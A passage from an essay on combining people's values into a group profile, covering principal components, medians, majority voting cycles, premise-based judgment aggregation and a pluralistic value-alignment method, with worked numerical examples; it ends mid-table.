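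Preferring 30 per cent, however, depends on an unstated assumption that each person has an ideal tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. Without that assumption, if the two values are completely opposed and the group scores options by a weighted sum, the half-and-half profile gives every rate the same score. With ideal rates of 20 and 40 per cent, and dissatisfaction that grows with the square of the distance, total dissatisfaction is 200 at a rate of 30 per cent and 400 at either 20 or 40. The assumption of an ideal point comes from knowing something about taxes, not from the averaging or the component analysis.

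Now suppose Ana's religion forbids work on Saturday and Ben's forbids it on Sunday. The survey answers could again produce one dimension with Ana and Ben at opposite ends. A compromise halfway between them might close the shops on Saturday afternoon and Sunday morning, which would keep neither day holy. A town could let each community keep its own day, but no point on the dimension represents that arrangement. Goetz's soldier who also tries to love his enemies has a similar problem. These conflicts within a dimension are real, but a method that counts only conflict between dimensions leaves them out.

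Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using survey correlations, because both produce a component with opposed loadings. They would have to ask people who score near the middle what they want in particular situations. If those people resemble the apparent moderates in Broockman's work who chose extreme policies from both sides, the midpoint of the dimension does not represent a moderate position that anyone holds.

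### Dimensions that fit only the people surveyed

Goetz's warning about overfitting concerns a different weakness. Components are constructed to be uncorrelated among the people whose answers produced them, but they may be correlated among other people.

In the four-person survey, the sum of the two ratings is uncorrelated with their difference (rules minus customs), but the two can be correlated in another group. Suppose four people in the next street give ratings of (1, 2), (1, 2), (5, 4) and (5, 4) for rules and customs. Their sums are 3, 3, 9 and 9 and their differences are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the sum and difference are perfectly correlated.

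Goetz was therefore too pessimistic about the original sample, where the added conflict between components is exactly zero. Among new people, some covariance returns, and the added conflict can be positive or negative, depending on how the dimensions are linked. If people mostly hold compatible values together, as Goetz assumed, it will usually be positive, and his prediction will be right for new people.

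The size of the problem depends mainly on how many people answered and how many questions they answered. With a fixed list of values, the sample's components approach the population's as more people take part. Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*, studied the case where the number of variables is also large. They simulated 100 people from three groups, with 5,000 measurements each, and estimated that new people's scores would be about 0.47 times as large as the original sample's on the first component and 0.33 times on the second. Because a score of zero means an average person, using such components in a town would make residents outside the original sample appear more moderate than they are.

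Their formula for large samples is:

shrinkage = (λ − 1) / (λ − 1 + γ)

Here λ is the variance of the true component as a multiple of the background noise, and γ is the number of variables divided by the number of people. Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey had 57 items and 53,472 people, so a component with twice the variance of the noise would shrink by about 0.1 per cent. With 1,000 items and 500 people, γ is 2, and a component with ten times the variance of the noise would shrink to 0.82 of its size. The formula applies only when λ is greater than 1 + √γ, which is about 2.4 in this second case. A component with only twice the variance of the noise falls below that limit, so its estimate would tend to have no relation to the true component.

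Goetz feared a thousand overfitted components. That could happen with thousands of finely divided values and few respondents, but ten values have only ten components. With very long lists of values, even the first few components may be unreliable. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes errors in the leading components as perhaps the least recognised of the known difficulties with such data.

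People's positions on a latent dimension can be more reliable than the description of that dimension. *Adjusting systematic bias in high dimensional principal component scores* (2017) finds that scores remain useful in moderately large samples even when the loadings, which are used to interpret the dimension, are unreliable. A town might therefore rank its residents roughly correctly without knowing exactly what the dimension represents.

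Researchers can check for overfitting by predicting data they have set aside. *A new approach to handling factorial moment correlations through principal component analysis* (2024) does this with physics data, leaving out one measurement at a time and predicting it from the others. The error was lowest with 38 of a possible 119 components, but almost the same with anywhere from about 25 to 45. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), components reconstructed 220 held-out samples better as the training data grew from 100 samples to 2,000. Researchers could test a values survey the same way, and could also check whether the components stay uncorrelated in a held-out half of the answers.

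### Reliable components and real values

Passing such a test would still not show that a component is one of Goetz's independent latent values. In *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, Hope, Price and colleagues (2024) tested whether components match latent variables, using artificial data they had generated from known latent variables. Each simulation produced 100 observed variables from 2, 5 or 10 latent ones. A component passed if it correlated significantly with one latent variable, and did so more strongly than with any other latent variable and more strongly than any other component did.

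| Condition in the simulations | Average share of components that passed |
|---|---|
| 2 latent variables | 57.9% |
| 5 latent variables | 34.9% |
| 10 latent variables | 19.8% |
| Uncorrelated latent variables | 45.4% |
| Latent variables with an average correlation of 0.5 | 29.6% |
| 100 people | 29.9% |
| 1,000 people | 45.1% |

These averages cover many combinations of settings, including some chosen to violate the method's assumptions, and the method did very well in the best case. But a researcher with real data doesn't know which case applies. Neither the share of variance a component explained nor its reappearance in a second sample reliably showed whether it was real. Rotating the components, a common way of making them easier to interpret, did not help either. Hope and colleagues studied principal components, so a more thorough factor analysis might do better. Their results still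 suggest that Goetz's condition is hard to verify, particularly if people have more than a few latent values or if those values are correlated.

Goetz asked for values that are both independent and uncorrelated, and these are different requirements. Suppose a town's residents are split equally between the left, centre and right, with positions scored −1, 0 and 1. People on the left and right care intensely about politics (scored 1), and people in the centre do not care at all (scored 0). Position and intensity are uncorrelated, with a covariance of zero, but they are not independent, because anyone who knows a resident's position also knows their intensity.

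Zero covariance is enough for Goetz's measure, because his formula multiplies strengths only two at a time, but it does not ensure that the average is representative. The average resident has a position of 0 and an intensity of 0.67, and so appears to be a fairly committed centrist, but every centrist in the town is indifferent.

Even if factor analysis found fully independent dimensions, averaging along them could still produce a profile that represents no one. If residents are equally likely to be at −1 or 1 on each of two independent dimensions, a quarter of the town is at each corner of a square, and the average is at the centre, where there are no residents.

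### Counting five items as one

Sorting values into dimensions does change how the group uses its profile to choose between options. Suppose a survey has five items about tradition and one about freedom, and a proposed law scores +1 on each tradition item and −1 on freedom. The law's overall score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, if every item has the same weight, but (1 − 1)/2, or 0, if the two dimensions have the same weight.

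*Chapter 6 Weights*, which covers combining 27 indicators into an index of inclusive growth, warns that giving correlated indicators equal weights can cause this kind of double counting. In the example, someone who wanted the law to pass could add five more questions about tradition. This would raise the law's score to 0.82 if counted by item, but leave it at 0 if counted by dimension.

This is consistent with the finding that the average stays the same, because the group's mean answers to the six questions are identical in both calculations. But each tradition item's weight in the decision falls from a sixth to a tenth, and the freedom item's weight rises from a sixth to a half.

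It is less clear when correlated items are duplicates, because items can also be correlated when the same people hold several different values. Five ways of asking whether customs matter should probably count once. But answers about a temple, a local dialect, a yearly festival, a craft and the care of graves may be strongly correlated because the same people care about all five. By those people's values, a plan that saves all five still does more good than a plan that saves one.

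In *Ethics is not geometry*, Goetz himself expected different values to be correlated in how people carry them out, because it is efficient for evolution to reuse the same decision-making processes. An analyst who treated all such correlations as duplication would merge distinct values. To decide whether to count items once or five times, the analyst therefore has to read the items as well as the correlations.

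### Who sets the weights of the dimensions?

When dimensions are weighted equally, the result depends on how many dimensions the analyst recognises. If two of the five tradition items concern religion and the analyst makes religion a separate dimension, the law's score becomes (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Different methods and questionnaires have suggested anywhere from two to five dimensions of values, so the analyst has to choose how many to use. *Chapter 6 Weights* points out that weights reflect value judgements whatever method produces them, and that even an "unweighted" index has implicit weights.

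Another option is to weight each component by the share of variation it captures. This can bring back the double counting. Suppose the six items all have a variance of 1, the tradition items correlate at 0.6 with one another, and none of them correlates with freedom. The tradition component then has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, compared with 1 for freedom. If the group keeps only these two components, tradition gets 77 per cent of the weight and the law scores 0.55.

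Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because it measures how much people differ. In Goetz's three-value example, both people hold B at full strength, so B has no variance and belongs to no component. Weighting components by variance would therefore give no weight to the one value everyone agrees on.

The units of measurement also affect the result. The notes in *4.2 PCA* illustrate this with the 2019–20 English football league. Goals varied much more between teams than wins did, so they dominated the first component. This put Manchester City ahead of Liverpool, although Liverpool had won 32 matches to City's 26. After the analyst rescaled every column to have the same variance, Liverpool came first. Similarly, in a values survey, a question with answers from 0 to 100 would dominate questions with answers from 1 to 5. Standardising the answers prevents this, but it also treats a small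 difference of opinion on one question as equal to a large difference on another.

The members could instead set the weights themselves, for example by dividing 100 points between tradition and freedom. The law would then score above zero only if they gave tradition more than half the points on average. This lets the people whose values are at stake make the value judgement, but they need to know what each dimension covers. Someone may take "tradition" to mean family dinners, while the five questions behind the label were about religion and obedience.

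## What if each dimension is settled by a median or a vote?

Because averaging is linear, a group that averages along latent dimensions gets the same profile as one that averages the surface values. Medians and majority votes are not linear, so when a group uses them, the resulting profile can depend on which dimensions it chooses. Both methods work best when everyone's views fit a single dimension.

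### One shared dimension

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rank three sources of electricity.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | coal | gas | wind |
| Ben | gas | wind | coal |
| Cleo | wind | coal | gas |

Two of the three prefer coal to gas, two prefer gas to wind, and two prefer wind to coal. Whichever source the group chooses, a majority would prefer another, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

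*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) describes how people could place these sources on a line. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. Gas is in the middle, but Cleo ranks it last. If she ranked gas second and coal third, the cycle would disappear, because gas would beat coal with Ben's and Cleo's votes and beat wind with Ana's and Ben's.

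In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that this works in general. A group's rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With single-peaked rankings and an odd number of people, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a two-way vote. If the other option is to the right of that favourite, the median person and everyone to their left vote against it, and they are a majority. The same argument works for options on the left. As List points out, unanimity would also remove Condorcet's paradox, but Black's result shows that people can avoid the paradox without agreeing on what to choose.

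A median on a single numerical scale has a similar justification. Dietrich and List note that, with an odd number of members, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. The median also discourages exaggeration. A member who wants a higher value cannot raise the median by asking for even more, and asking for less can only move it further from what they want.

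In 2003, Christian List proposed a related condition for yes-or-no judgments, called unidimensional alignment. It orders the people instead of the options. A group meets the condition if its members can be put in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. The median member is always on the larger side, so the majority's answers match that member's. If the median member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

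The earlier vote on a curfew fails this condition. Anyone who is alone in an answer would have to stand at one end of the line, and each of the three voters was alone on one question. Only Cleo denied that security was a priority, only Ben denied that a curfew would serve security, and only Ana wanted the curfew. No order works, because a line has only two ends. If Cleo had also denied that a curfew would serve security, the order Ana, Ben, Cleo would work for all three questions, and the majority would have given Ben's answers, which are consistent.

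A latent dimension would guarantee alignment if a person's position on it determined all their answers, with a cut-off for each question. The dimensions researchers find in surveys don't guarantee alignment, because they predict answers only approximately.

### Does discussion produce a shared dimension?

List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings people closer to a shared dimension, using data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups and question experts or policymakers, then answer the same questions again. The nine polls covered thirteen issues in total, and participants ranked three to five options on each issue they were asked about.

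For each issue, List and colleagues found the order of options that made as many people's rankings as possible single-peaked, and calculated the share of people whose rankings fitted that order. That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points, but the change depended on how much attention the issue had already received.

| Issues | Share fitting one order before | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
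| Seven little-discussed policy issues, such as how to supply electricity in Texas | 49% | 63% |
| Three sets of goals for electricity supply | 31% | 42% |
| Three widely discussed issues, such as whether Australia should become a republic | 75% | 74% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because more people fit an order by chance when there are fewer options. If nobody is indifferent between options, the share who fit can't be lower than two-thirds with three options, or one-third with four. The widely discussed issues all had three options, and the others had four or five. When List and colleagues roughly adjusted for this, they still found increases only on the less discussed issues.

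The largest increase, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to a state requirement. Organisers had half the participants discuss tax sharing first and the other half the local airport. In both groups, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came in the period when people discussed it, which suggests that the discussion itself contributed to it.

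Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so participants did not simply converge on the same answer. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the participants who knew the most at the end moved 15 points closer to a shared order, compared with 5 points for the rest. List and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were learning about the issues and not just copying political leaders.

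The electricity goals are the closest to a value profile, because people ranked aims such as low cost, a clean environment and reliable supply. Even after a weekend of discussion, only 42 per cent of people on average fitted any single order of those goals. The best-fitting order also changed after discussion on eight of the thirteen issues, so an analyst could find different dimensions in surveys taken before and after it.

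These polls produced no cycles, even where opinions fit a shared dimension poorly. On every issue, before and after the discussion, there was an option that no other option could beat in a majority vote. A shared dimension guarantees such an option, but groups often have one even without a shared dimension.

### Medians on several dimensions

When people differ in more than one way, the median can depend on how the group describes its choices. Suppose a town is deciding how much to add to its spending on parks and roads. Ana wants 1 million for parks, Ben wants 1 million for roads, and Cleo wants no new spending.

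| | Parks | Roads | Total | Parks minus roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

If the town takes the median for parks and the median for roads, it spends nothing. If it instead takes the medians of the total and of the difference between the two, it spends 0.5 million on each, even though nobody has changed their mind. Taking means gives the same budget either way, a third of a million for each.

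The sum and difference are also the principal components of these three profiles. The difference accounts for 75 per cent of the variation and the sum accounts for the rest. With medians, the result also depends on how many components the analyst keeps. Keeping both gives (0.5, 0.5). Keeping only the difference gives (1/3, 1/3), because the analyst starts from the group mean and adds a median score of zero. Taking medians on the original dimensions gives (0, 0).

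With three dimensions, the median can be worse for everyone than the mean. Suppose Ana gives all her weight to security, Ben gives all of his to freedom, and Cleo gives all of hers to tradition, so their profiles are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each value gets a weight of 0 from two of the three members, so the median profile is (0, 0, 0). It is a distance of 1 from each member, while the mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is about 0.82 away. The median also isn't a valid profile if the weights have to add up to 1.

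This cannot happen with two dimensions and an odd number of members. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, cite a proof that in this case no alternative is better for everyone than the median, if people simply prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal. With three or more dimensions, the median can fall outside the region that the members' profiles span, as it does here.

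The group can repair the inconsistency by making the total weight one of its axes. Every member's total is 1, so the median total is also 1. If the other two axes are security minus freedom, and security plus freedom minus twice tradition, their medians are 0 and 1. The resulting profile is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which ignores Cleo's only value. If the group pairs freedom with tradition instead, the same procedure gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), which ignores Ana's only value. Both profiles are consistent, but whoever chooses the axes decides which member's value gets no weight.

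### Choosing the axes

Governments face the same choice when they decide what to put to a vote. Before 1974, the United States Congress voted on spending requests one at a time, and the total was their sum. A law passed that year required Congress to vote on the total first. Voting on the total can raise or lower spending, though many people expected the law to reduce deficits. In the example of parks and roads, it raises spending from nothing to 1 million. If Cleo had wanted 1 million for each, it would have lowered spending from 2 million to 1 million.

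Gershkov and colleagues asked which axes give the best outcome when voters decide each one by simple majority. They assume that a voter's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the outcome and that voter's ideal. The mean then minimises total dissatisfaction, but it rewards exaggeration. The median resists exaggeration and can be further from the ideal outcome. For each dimension, the cost of using it is:

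average squared distance from the median = variance + (mean − median)²

The mean and median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so choosing the median instead of the mean at most doubles the average dissatisfaction. In the parks example, total dissatisfaction is about 1.33 at the mean, 2 if people vote separately on parks and roads, and 1.5 if they vote separately on the total and the difference.

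When preferences on the two issues vary in the same way, voting on the total and difference is often better than voting on the original issues. Wanting more for parks than roads is then as common as the reverse, so the difference has a median and mean of zero, and voting can move the outcome away from the mean only on the total. Gershkov and colleagues also prove that voting on the total and difference achieves at least 88 per cent of the best possible result in large groups if preferences on the two issues are independent and have the same distribution, from a broad class that includes the bell curve. For arbitrary issues and preferences, the guarantee is only 50 per cent.

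They also show that if people's positions on two issues are independent, then under weak conditions some other pair of axes gives a better outcome. Those axes mix the issues, and people's positions on them are correlated. The independent values that Goetz hoped a thorough factor analysis would find may therefore be the wrong ones to vote on. However, if positions on each dimension are spread symmetrically, the mean and median coincide and changing the axes cannot help.

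Choosing good axes requires knowing how preferences are distributed, and someone with that knowledge could choose axes that favour their side. The protection against exaggeration also depends on the axes being fixed in advance. If an analyst derives them from the members' answers, a member might gain by giving answers that change the axes.

### Voting on whole profiles

A group could avoid choosing axes by voting directly on complete profiles, but this can bring back cycles. Suppose Ana cares only about security, Ben only about freedom, and Cleo only about tradition. They consider three compromises, and each person prefers the one closest to their own profile.

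| | Security | Freedom | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Profile Q | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Profile R | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The profiles contain the same three numbers in different places, so each person prefers whichever gives their own value more weight. Ben and Cleo vote for Q over P, Ana and Cleo for R over Q, and Ana and Ben for P over R.

Suppose options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, people prefer points closer to their own ideal, and every point loses a majority vote to some other point. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other.

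For example, our three members could start with equal weights. Ana and Ben would vote to replace them with (0.5, 0.5, 0). Ana and Cleo would then vote for (0.75, 0, 0.25), and Ben and Cleo would vote to replace that with (0, 0.2, 0.8). After three votes, tradition has 80 per cent of the weight and security has none. Ana and Ben would then vote to go back to equal weights, so the result depends on who chooses the proposals and when the voting stops.

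According to Gershkov and colleagues, models with several dimensions rarely have an option that beats all others. Voting on one dimension at a time stops the cycle and gives a definite answer because nobody can propose changing two dimensions at once, but a majority can still prefer another option to the result. In the parks example, Ana and Ben would both prefer spending 0.5 million each on parks and roads to spending nothing, but they cannot propose this package if the town votes on the two separately.

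A higher voting threshold can also stop cycles. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that in a large group, no proposal can replace the mean if doing so requires at least 64 per cent of the vote. Their result requires the distribution of preferences across the group to have a single broad peak, as a bell curve does, so it does not cover a town split into distant camps.

### Deep values as premises

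A dimension-by-dimension rule settles each latent dimension and then derives the surface values from the results. In yes-or-no decisions, this resembles voting on premises, where the group votes on the reasons for a policy and derives its decision from the results. The decision cannot contradict the reasons, so the doctrinal paradox does not arise.

*The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) requires the group's answer on each premise to depend only on members' answers to that premise, and to match those answers when they are unanimous. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich, 2015) extends the approach to any order of priority among issues. A group could therefore settle its deepest values first, then more specific values, then policies.

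However, a group can follow its members' unanimous answers about the premises and still go against a conclusion they all share. Suppose a policy is acceptable only if it serves liberty, security and equality, and each of three people thinks it fails to serve a different one.

| | Serves liberty? | Serves security? | Serves equality? | Accept the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | yes | yes | no |
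| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority on each value | yes | yes | yes | yes, if derived from the values |

All three reject the policy, but it passes when they vote on the premises. In a similar example from Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), the judges all think a defendant owes no damages, but their majority findings require him to pay.

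A higher threshold solves this problem. If more than two-thirds of a group's members must accept that a policy serves each of the three values, then fewer than a third can reject any given value. Even if no member rejects more than one, somebody must accept all three and therefore the policy. The required majority rises with the number of values, and with ten it must exceed 90 per cent.

Thresholds do not help when some values can substitute for others. Suppose a policy is acceptable if it serves at least two of liberty, security, equality and tradition. Ana, Ben and Cleo all think it serves liberty. Ana thinks it also serves security, Ben equality, and Cleo tradition. Each of them accepts the policy, but liberty is the only value that a majority thinks it serves, so the group rejects it. Lowering the threshold to one vote in three would correct this but create the opposite mistake. If nobody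 thought the policy served liberty and everything else stayed the same, each person would see one value served and reject the policy, but the group would count three and approve it.

Nehring proves that the problem is general. He considers groups that settle each premise separately, and decisions in which accepting another premise never turns a yes into a no. If such a decision depends on at least five premises, and no single premise is necessary or sufficient, the only rules that never override unanimity are dictatorships, which always follow the same member. Decisions with a simpler structure sometimes allow better rules, such as the higher threshold.

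Replacing votes with averages does not remove the difficulty. Nehring imagines two partners considering an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. They should invest only if the chance that both happen is above 10 per cent.

| | Chance of event 1 | Chance of event 2 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
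| Partner 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average for each event | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both partners would refuse the investment, but averaging their estimates would lead them to accept it. Geometric means would give 30 per cent for each event and 9 per cent for both, so the partners would still refuse. But Nehring shows that for some combinations of events, no rule that treats members equally and combines their estimates for each event separately can always respect unanimity.

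A group can protect unanimity by considering all the judgments together. One rule Nehring describes picks the consistent set of answers whose least popular answer has the most support. It never overrides a unanimous judgment, because that would mean choosing an answer nobody supports. But the group's answer on one premise can then change because members change their minds about another. In his example of a seven-member court, two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty to take care. As a result, the court changes its finding on whether he was negligent, although no judge has changed their view on negligence. Nehring considers this troubling when the evidence on the two questions is unrelated.

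Voting on values also requires everyone to accept the same link between those values and the decision. If Ana thinks a policy can be acceptable without serving equality, the group cannot derive a decision from its votes on values until it settles that disagreement. A latent-dimension method usually takes these links from a statistical model fitted to the whole group, so it can apply links to people who would reject them.

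### Agreement for different reasons

Nehring thinks that whether it is reasonable to override a unanimous group depends on why its members are deciding. If the partners are investing their own money, he considers their shared refusal a strong reason not to invest. Neither believes that the chance of success is 25 per cent, so telling them to act on that figure would be paternalistic. If they are trustees managing money for a child, their own preferences carry no weight, and their estimates are only evidence of what would be best for the child.

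The three-value policy illustrates why unanimity might matter less in the second case. Suppose Ana thought the policy failed all three values and Ben and Cleo thought it failed none. The vote on each value would still be two to one, but two people would accept the policy, whereas nobody does in the original table. The only difference is how the doubts are distributed among the members. Nehring argues that this distribution should not affect the group's conclusion if the evidence about each value is separate.

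Nehring's argument oddly implies that a single trustee with either person's estimates should refuse the investment, while the two acting together may be right to make it, even though they have no additional information. He accepts this and suggests that a group with shared responsibility has its own point of view. Most decisions about a town's values fall between his two cases, because residents both live under the policy and answer for its effects on others. He leaves such cases open.

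Mongin, who gave the example of a bridge that people wanted for conflicting reasons, has a different argument for discounting such spurious unanimity, one that does not depend on anyone being irrational. He argues that an outside observer who decides for the group needs reasons, that a preference is not itself a reason, and that the observer may draw only on what the members think. When the members' reasons conflict, the observer therefore has no basis for deciding.

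The three people who reject the policy fit this description fairly well. Ana rejects it because of liberty, but Ben and Cleo both think she is wrong about that. Ben's and Cleo's objections are each rejected by the other two people as well. But all three agree that the policy fails at least one necessary condition, and someone who cared only about avoiding a bad policy might find that enough to reject it. Mongin's argument weakens the objection to approving the policy, but the group still needs some other reason to trust its premise votes.

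People can also have different reasons that do not conflict. Suppose support for charity is the sum of scores on the latent dimensions of compassion, religious faith and civic pride. Ana scores 1 on compassion, Ben on faith and Cleo on civic pride, and each scores 0 on the other two, so all three support charity with a strength of 1. The median on every dimension is 0, so a group that settles each dimension by its median gives charity no support. Mongin's argument does little to justify this result, because Ana's compassion does not count against Ben's faith or Cleo's civic pride. Averaging would give each dimension a score of 1/3 and keep the group's support for charity at 1.

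## What can replace a single average?

Averages, medians and majority votes all combine profiles one component at a time, whether the components are surface values, premises or latent dimensions, so the resulting group profile may be inconsistent. A group can avoid this by adopting one member's whole profile, searching for the consistent profile closest to everyone's, or keeping more than one profile.

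### Adopting one member's profile

Any member's profile satisfies every constraint the members share, whether on numbers, rankings or yes-or-no judgments, and keeps every conclusion they agree on. Each of the three people who voted separately on liberty, security and equality would have rejected the policy that their combined votes approved. Ana and Ben's festival would also go ahead, as long as the group took both its weights and its ratings from the same person.

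The simplest way to choose a member is at random. Goetz's comparison favours this because the drawn profile is, on average, only as internally conflicted as the average member's. Members also have no reason to exaggerate, since their answers matter only if they are drawn. If 30 of a town's 100 residents put tradition first, tradition has a 30 per cent chance of coming first in the town's profile.

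Over many draws, the average weight of each value equals the group mean, but a single draw might leave the town with the values of its most unusual resident for years. If dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between a person's profile and the group's, a random draw causes, on average, twice as much total dissatisfaction as the mean. For example, if two people differ by 2 on one value, the mean is 1 away from each, so the squared distances add up to 2. Either person's profile is 0 away from one and 2 away from the other, so the squared distances add up to 4.

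A group can avoid eccentric choices by picking its most representative member, the one whose profile has the smallest total distance from the others. Ulle Endriss and Umberto Grandi studied rules of this kind for yes-or-no judgments in 2014. The table applies the idea to the value weights of Ana, Ben and Cleo from the first example, adding up the differences in percentage points.

| | Security | Freedom | Tradition | Total distance from all members |
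|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 71.4 | 0 | 28.6 | 237 |
| Ben | 41.2 | 52.9 | 5.9 | 212 |
| Cleo | 5.9 | 35.3 | 58.8 | 237 |
| Mean | 39.5 | 29.4 | 31.1 | 182 |

Ben is the most representative. The best possible compromise among all sets of weights adding up to 100 has a total of 176, and Ben's total is 20 per cent higher.

In a group of n people, the most representative member's total distance from the others is at most 2 − 2/n times the smallest possible total, which is 1.33 times for three people and just under 2 for a large group. This limit holds because the direct distance between two members can't be longer than a detour through the best compromise, X. Adding up the detours from one member to each of the others, then averaging over all members, gives 2 − 2/n times the members' total distance from X. The average member's total distance is therefore within the limit, and so is the average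 result of a random draw. The most representative member does at least as well as the average member, so the limit applies there too.

Some groups reach the limit. Suppose 100 residents each want only one project, and no two want the same one. A list with no projects differs from each resident's list on one project, for a total of 100 differences. Any one resident's list differs from each of the other 99 lists on two projects, for a total of 198.

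Choosing the most representative member can leave a minority with no influence. If 60 residents share one profile and 40 share another, the chosen member always comes from the 60, however strongly the 40 disagree. An average would move 40 per cent of the way towards the minority, and a random draw would give the minority a 40 per cent chance of deciding the whole profile. A member who is representative overall may also be unrepresentative on a particular value. Ben, for example, gives tradition 6 per cent, although the group's mean is 31 per cent.

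### Searching for the closest profile

The group could also choose the profile closest to all its members' profiles, even if no member holds it. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) describes each agent with two tables. A judgment matrix records how far each action harms or promotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1. A preference matrix compares the values in pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference. For example, an entry of 0.75 for environmental protection over economic growth means a fairly strong preference for protection.

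The method then chooses the group's entries to minimise:

total disagreement = sum over members and entries of (member's influence × gap^p)

The gap is the difference between a member's entry and the group's. The number p determines how much large gaps count compared with small ones. The best group entry is the median when p = 1 and the mean, weighted by influence, when p = 2. As p approaches infinity, only the largest gap matters, and the best group entry is halfway between the members' lowest and highest entries.

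Suppose five people rate a value 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10.

| p | Group's rating | Sum of gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| Infinity | 5.5 | 18.5 | 4.5 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work in calling p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total gap, and p = infinity egalitarian, because it minimises the worst gap. Whether these names fit depends on how gaps affect welfare. If people's dissatisfaction grew with the square of the gap, the mean would be the utilitarian choice. The worst gap is also the largest on any single entry, not the overall gap for the person whose profile fits worst, so someone who differs from the group by 0.4 on every entry has less influence on the result than someone who differs by 0.5 on one.

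### European countries and a Dutch town

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 34 countries in the European Values Study. They treated each country as one agent with two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its people who considered religion important, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The judgment matrices recorded what religious and non-religious people in each country thought of divorce and of same-sex couples as parents. The researchers meant the example to illustrate the method, not to describe European values realistically.

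Lera Leri later reported results for more values of p. An entry above 0.5 means that the group prefers religiosity.

| p | All countries have equal influence | Influence depends on population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When influence depends on population, the preferred value changes between p = 2 and p = 3. When p is infinite, influence, and therefore population, has no effect because the result depends only on the two extreme values. That result, 0.580, is halfway between the values for Czechia and Georgia, and the other 32 countries could give any answers between those two without changing it. A high p therefore protects whoever is furthest from the rest, which may not be the minority that most needs protection.

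The result of 0.504 slightly favors religiosity, but a result slightly favoring permissiveness would have fitted the countries equally well. Seventeen countries are above 0.5 and 17 are below it. The two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and every number between them gives the same total disagreement.

Something similar explains a difference between the two papers. At p = infinity, Lera-Leri and colleagues give 0.234 for the group's judgment of divorce under permissiveness, while Lera Leri gives 0.159. The widest disagreement concerns same-sex parents, whom non-religious people rate at −0.85 in Azerbaijan and 0.70 in Iceland. Any group value for that judgment must differ from at least one of these ratings by 0.775 or more. The group's judgment of divorce can be anywhere between about −0.01 and 0.32 without creating a gap that large, so both figures are optimal under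 the formula.

Lera Leri also applied the method to 795 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices. An earlier study had used the points and explanations to estimate how each person ranked five values and which values they considered relevant to each policy.

| Value | Group's rank at p = 1 | At p = 2 | At p = infinity |
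|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2 | 2.14 | 3 |
| Nature and landscape | 2 | 2.53 | 3 |
| Leadership | 3 | 2.90 | 3 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2.90 | 3 |
| Self-determination | 3 | 2.91 | 3 |

At p = infinity the group's ranking is a five-way tie, so the group has no priorities. This reduces the largest gap between a person's rank and the group's from 3 places to 2, but raises the average gap by about 8 per cent. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the ranking is for, and a tie doesn't help a municipality that has to choose a policy.

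Combining the yes-or-no judgments of relevance worked less well. The most common link, made by 45 per cent of participants, was between leadership and the policy of letting the municipality take the lead. No link had a majority, so the median group profile contains no links between values and policies. At p = infinity, every link is 0.5, because at least one person made each link and at least one did not. Only the mean shows which links were common.

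### Can the group's preferences form a cycle?

Lera-Leri and colleagues allow preference matrices to contain yes-or-no answers, with 1 for "prefers the first value" and 0 for "prefers the second". Suppose Ana ranks security first, then freedom, then tradition. Ben ranks freedom first, then tradition, then security, and Cleo ranks tradition first, then security, then freedom.

| | Security over freedom | Freedom over tradition | Tradition over security |
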